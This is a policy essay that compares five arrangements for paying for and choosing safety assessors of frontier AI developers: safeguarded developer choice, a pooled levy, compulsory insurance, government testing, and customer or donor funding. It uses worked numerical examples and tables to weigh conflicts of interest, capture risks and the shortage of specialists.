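AI assessors lack the advantages that seem to keep paid inspectors of ships and electrical goods honest, so it probably matters more who pays and chooses them. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, including payment by insurers or business customers, industry levies, and funds run by a regulator. They recommend none of them because there is so little evidence of how well they work, and call for research instead.

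The table compares five arrangements for frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who selects the assessor? | Who sets the price? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice, with safeguards | The developer | The developer | The two parties | Government, through licences and back-checks |
| Pooled levy with assignment | All developers | A neutral body | The neutral body | The neutral body or an agency above it |
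| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | The insurer and the assessor | The insurer, which pays when an assessment is wrong |
| Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Legislators, courts and the press |
| Customers, investors or donors | Whoever wants the assessment | The same people | The two parties | Mostly nobody |

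### Adding safeguards to the developer's choice

The smallest change would keep the arrangement Hadfield and Clark propose, in which developers hire and pay their assessors, and add rules to limit the harm from the conflict of interest. The fee could not depend on the result. Assessors would disclose their other dealings with the developer, and their staff would have to wait a year or two before moving to or from it. Someone else would repeat some of the tests, and an assessor that cheated would lose its licence.

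Developers have begun with much less than this. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, and undergo independent quality review. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor.

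The best evidence for this approach comes from auditing, where foreign audit firms open to American inspection were stricter than those that were not, although clients chose and paid both. Inspection could work by raising the chance that a cover-up is exposed. In the earlier example, the assessor with three frontier clients would lose $4 million on average by reporting a problem, and $30 million if it concealed the problem and was exposed. With a 5% chance of exposure, concealment costs only $1.5 million on average, so the assessor conceals the problem. Suppose a public inspector repeats one assessment in five and recognises half of the cover-ups it examines. The chance of exposure rises to about 15%, and concealment costs about $4.4 million on average, slightly more than reporting the problem. If the inspector repeated every assessment, concealment would cost nearly $16 million on average.

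The main objection is that the developer can still replace a strict assessor. Frequent official visits did not stop Chile's vehicle-testing stations from becoming lenient once drivers could choose between them. Back-checks also do little about an assessor that sincerely believes its generous report.

Supporters could reply that a law can restrict dismissal while still letting the developer choose its assessor initially. The law could give each assessor a single term of several years that the developer cannot shorten or renew, and require an explanation when an assessor leaves early. American public companies already have to announce a change of auditor and disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. The old auditor can tell regulators if it thinks the company's account is wrong. These rules would make it harder for a developer to punish a strict assessor, but the developer could still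 look for a lenient one at the start.

### The clearinghouse plan

A more ambitious plan would stop developers choosing their assessors at all. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh set it out in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo published in September. They propose a federal clearinghouse with four tasks:

- It would oversee AI auditing firms, with direct government involvement.
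- It would accredit firms that meet minimum benchmarks and standards.
- It would provide steady funding, so that new firms could afford to enter the field.
- It would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an accredited firm to each audit.

The money would come from an opt-in fee on the industry, so a developer would help pay for auditing without hiring the firm that audits it. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their plan with crash tests, drug approval and financial auditing, but in financial auditing companies still choose their auditors.

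They want private firms to do the audits partly because they expect independent federal agencies to become weaker. They cite two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to their plan. A federal clearinghouse would decide which firms can audit AI and which developer each one audits, so a president who controlled it would have considerable influence over the results.

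Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie had proposed a similar fund without a federal agency in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading developers would each contribute about 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. Investment at the top companies then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as a large American company's audit fee. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund could penalise a company that retaliated.

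Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the fund's founding members and supply its first money. This would start the fund quickly, but the companies awaiting assessment would then help design it and write its rules.

The Gujarat trial, in which assigned auditors made far fewer false reports, is the strongest evidence for any of the five arrangements. But it is much weaker evidence for a fund that assigns assessors and never repeats their tests, and nobody has tried the similar plan that Al Franken proposed for rating agencies.

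### How a levy could unravel

An invented example shows why it matters that the fee is opt-in. Five developers each need two assessments a year, at $3 million per assessment. Back-checks add 10% to the $30 million total, so the fund needs $33 million a year. It could charge every developer the same amount or in proportion to revenue.

| Developer | Share of total revenue | Equal split | Split by revenue | Split by revenue after A leaves |
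|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $6.60m | $16.50m | – |
| B | 20% | $6.60m | $6.60m | $10.56m |
| C | 15% | $6.60m | $4.95m | $7.92m |
| D | 10% | $6.60m | $3.30m | $5.28m |
| E | 5% | $6.60m | $1.65m | $2.64m |
| Total | 100% | $33.00m | $33.00m | $26.40m |

An equal split is hard on small developers, since E pays as much as A but has a tenth of the revenue. Charging by revenue fixes this, but A then pays $16.5 million for assessments and back-checks that cost $6.6 million. If A can leave, it can buy the same work itself and save $9.9 million a year. The others must then pay 60% more to cover their own costs, which raises B's bill to $10.56 million and gives B a reason to leave as well. If B leaves, C has to pay $9.9 million, twice what it paid at the start, and may leave too.

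An equal split would not unravel this way, because each developer pays exactly what its own assessments cost. When A leaves, the fund's income and costs both fall by $6.6 million.

The option to leave also affects independence. Under the revenue split, A supplies half of the fund's income, so the fund would have to replace $9.9 million a year if A left. If a harsh report made A 20 percentage points more likely to leave, it would cost the fund about $2 million a year on average, much as it would cost an assessor that A had hired directly. Assigning assessors by lottery would make it hard for the fund to reward leniency, but the fund could still agree to narrower tests or stop using a firm that A complained about. An opt-in fee could therefore move the conflict of interest from the assessor to the body that assigns assessors.

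Developers also need a reason to opt in. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a different opt-in system, in which developers that accepted private certification would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Developers would be reluctant to give up that protection, but it has the same drawbacks as the liability shield in the 2025 version of SB 813. Connecticut's pilot offers a weaker reward. According to AI Frontiers, the state can approve up to five IVOs, and their certification will help a company in court without shielding it completely.

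A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the inspection of American auditors, avoids these problems. If Congress would accept only a voluntary fee, it could require members to join for five years at a time, so that no developer could leave right after a bad report.

### Who would capture the assigning body

The developers are the obvious candidates. They would supply the money and much of the technical knowledge, and five companies can coordinate easily. They could bargain over the scope of tests, much as drug companies bargain with the FDA over its deadlines.

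Assessors would have their own reasons to influence the body that assigns all their work. Established firms would gain from accreditation rules that kept newcomers out. They would also prefer the work to be shared evenly, since a weak firm could then keep its income without improving.

Politicians could do as much damage as either group, since they cut the budget for inspecting American auditors even though a compulsory levy funded it. A law could make such interference harder by fixing the levy's formula, assigning assessors by lottery, and giving the back-checks to a separate organisation, so that capturing one body would not be enough to control the whole system.

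For developers, a better objection than the risk of capture is that a lottery could assign them assessors with the wrong expertise. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models and SecureBio in biological risks, so neither could easily replace the other. The fund could hold a separate lottery for each kind of risk, though some kinds might have only one or two qualified firms. It could also let a developer reject an assessor for a stated reason, such as a competitor's stake in the firm, but allowing too many rejections would let the developer choose its own assessor again.

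### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Compulsory insurance would give the assessor a client that loses money when an assessment is too generous. AI Frontiers proposes it as a replacement for IVOs that developers choose. A developer would have to buy cover against the harm its AI might cause. The insurer would inspect the developer or hire an assessor to do so, then either set a price and conditions or refuse cover.

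Suppose the law requires $300 million of insurance. An insurer that puts the chance of a full claim at 2% a year expects to pay out $6 million a year, so if it charges $9 million, it expects to keep $3 million. If its assessor has missed a flaw that raises the chance to 5%, the expected payout is actually $15 million and the insurer will lose $6 million a year on average, whereas an IVO that missed the same flaw would still keep its fee.

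Insurers have improved safety in other industries, as with ships and electrical goods. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds the example of nuclear power. By the 1970s American insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at once in 20,000. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI.)

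Insurers have a weaker reason to prevent the worst disasters, because losses may exceed any policy. An accident that did $50 billion of damage would cost the insurer in the example $300 million, or 0.6% of the harm, so the insurer would gain no more from preventing it than from preventing a $300 million accident. Real policies would also cover only a small part of such a loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports limits of $25 million to $50 million from specialist AI insurers, and about $300 million of cover in total for OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds.

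CSIS proposes that government cover the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. This would compensate victims, but the insurer would still have little of its own money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how catastrophe bonds could bring in more private money. Investors put up cash and receive regular interest from the developer, but they can lose the cash if a defined disaster happens. A regulator could require developers to issue these bonds before granting a licence. Investors would then have a reason to demand good assessments, but someone would first have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough to settle who gets the money.

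Competition creates another problem, because the developer chooses its insurer. There are only a handful of frontier developers to insure, so an insurer that demanded expensive precautions could lose much of its business to a more lenient one. If claims were frequent, the lenient insurer would eventually lose money. But if a catastrophe happens once in a hundred years, an insurer could charge and inspect too little for a decade and probably still look successful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that insurers in other markets have underpriced risks to win customers.

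Trout's solution is a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is a nonprofit owned by its customers. Developers would insure one another against catastrophes, so each would want the others to be careful. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, pool safety research and have members review one another's incidents. Dattani works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

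If AI companies formed a mutual to assess them, assessors would no longer compete for clients, and members would lose money by excusing each other's mistakes. But the members would own their assessor, and they might all prefer standards that are cheap to meet where most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Review by competitors has a poor record too; Deloitte, for example, gave Arthur Andersen a clean report.

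Insurance may also be unavailable. CSIS says that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state officials had approved over 80% of such requests. One reason is that insurers cannot see how a company uses and controls its AI. Another is that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so insurers cannot rely on premiums from some customers to cover claims from others.

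The largest developers may not want outside cover either. The post *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* says they mostly don't need it and understand their risks much better than an insurer would. If the law required insurance, a developer could comply by setting up its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive, but it would then be assessing itself. Trout would ban captives for this purpose. If the industry did not form a mutual, he would have the government more or less force insurers to run a joint pool, like the pools they run for some nuclear risks.

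Even a willing insurer is trying to limit claims, not harm itself, and it can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by making a product safer. Trout reports that lawyers for cyber insurers have kept investigators' findings from the companies that suffered attacks. Clearer liability would help, and the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects disputes over who will have to pay.

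Trout thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes, because customers and competitors already punish companies for ordinary faults. The nuclear record gives this argument some support, but insurers had many reactors to learn from. With a hundred reactors, an incident that happens once in 400 reactor-years occurs about every four years. Insurers would learn much less from five AI developers, although Trout points out that they can test AI systems cheaply, unlike reactors. For now, insurance looks more promising for harms that lead to regular claims than for catastrophes.

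Insurance may not replace private assessors. One of CSIS's main recommendations is that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), because insurers need information about what happens inside AI companies. If the insurer hired the IVO, the developer would lose most of its influence over the assessment. If the developer hired the IVO and passed on its report, the conflict of interest would remain, but the insurer would at least have a financial reason to read the report sceptically.

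### Public money and public testers

Government could pay private assessors, as Anthropic has suggested, or employ its own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from nothing.

The hypothetical levy of $33 million would be a tiny expense for a national government, so cost is not the main obstacle. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far less. The US standards agency, NIST, has also begun some testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to prepare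 for the test.

Federal bank supervisors, who charge nothing for examinations, were stricter than state supervisors with the same banks, though fees can explain only part of the difference. The model by Bova and colleagues also tends to favour direct government regulation where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Public testers still need legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology found that under one proposal for compulsory government testing before release, the testers could not block a launch. If they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Developers could therefore launch faster if Congress failed to hire enough testers, and they could gain by supplying information slowly.

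Many critics worry more about secrecy and politics than about leniency. Federal agencies were sued in September 2026 over how little they had revealed about their testing of frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that a testing system kept in a "black box" could not build public trust. An administration could also be too harsh on a company it disliked. The Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS, and Anthropic might reasonably doubt that testers who answered to the same officials would be neutral.

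Publishing the test methods and most of the results would partly answer this criticism. The UK institute already publishes more about its evaluations than most governments do. A fixed term for the head of the testing body and a multi-year budget would also help, though a determined legislature could undo both. A private assessor could repeat some of the government's tests, just as government would check private assessors in the other arrangements.

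### Customers, investors and donors

People who rely on AI could pay for the assessment. Miles Brundage told Kahn that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models, to make sure the models work as promised and have no hidden risks. Some businesses already want more than the developer's assurances. Desai describes a joint service from the main American accountants' body and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

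In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, ratings are more accurate when users pay for them than when issuers pay, but the evidence from real rating agencies is mixed. Customers who need an assessment only to satisfy their own lawyers might prefer a generous one, as some insurers do with bond ratings.

A deeper problem is that customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank will want to know whether an AI agent could leak its data or make bad payments. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, because the victims would mostly be other people. Government is a very large customer and could partly solve this problem by requiring a thorough audit of any model it buys, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

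Donors can pay for tests that no customer would buy, but donations are unpredictable, and critics already attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Donations would be best spent on second opinions, which might improve the work of assessors hired by AI companies, just as competition from Egan-Jones seems to have improved S&P's ratings.

### Few experts and no right of entry

All five arrangements would draw on the same small group of specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including between 21 and 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the hypothetical levy's $33 million would pay for 110 people, perhaps a third of the field, to assess five companies. Some of the remaining specialists would have conflicts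 of interest, and the people doing back-checks should not have worked on the original assessments.

Higher and steadier pay for assessors should attract more specialists, which is a good argument for a generous levy or for Hadfield and Clark's market. But attracting them will take time, and developers can usually pay more. Long bans on moving between developers and assessors would make recruitment even harder.

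The small number of developers limits each arrangement. A hired assessor cannot easily replace a lost client, a lottery soon assigns the same assessor to the same developer again, and an insurer cannot spread its risk widely. Government testers have no clients to lose, but with only five companies to test, they may grow too close to the staff to stay independent.

Assessors also depend on the developer for access, no matter who pays them. An assigned assessor, an insurer's inspector and a customer's auditor all need to examine unreleased models and internal records and to talk to staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep this access, and METR, which is funded by donors, admitted feeling such pressure in its OpenAI inquiry. Insurers and large customers can refuse to do business with a developer that hides too much, but they will not always know what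 it has hidden.

A legal right of access would weaken this pressure under any of the five arrangements. Without one, a developer with no control over who assesses it or how much the assessor is paid could still decide which records the assessor reads. The law would have to state what assessors can see and when, and what happens if a developer refuses or delays. The right should also extend beyond finished models. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to examine training, internal oversight and serious incidents too.
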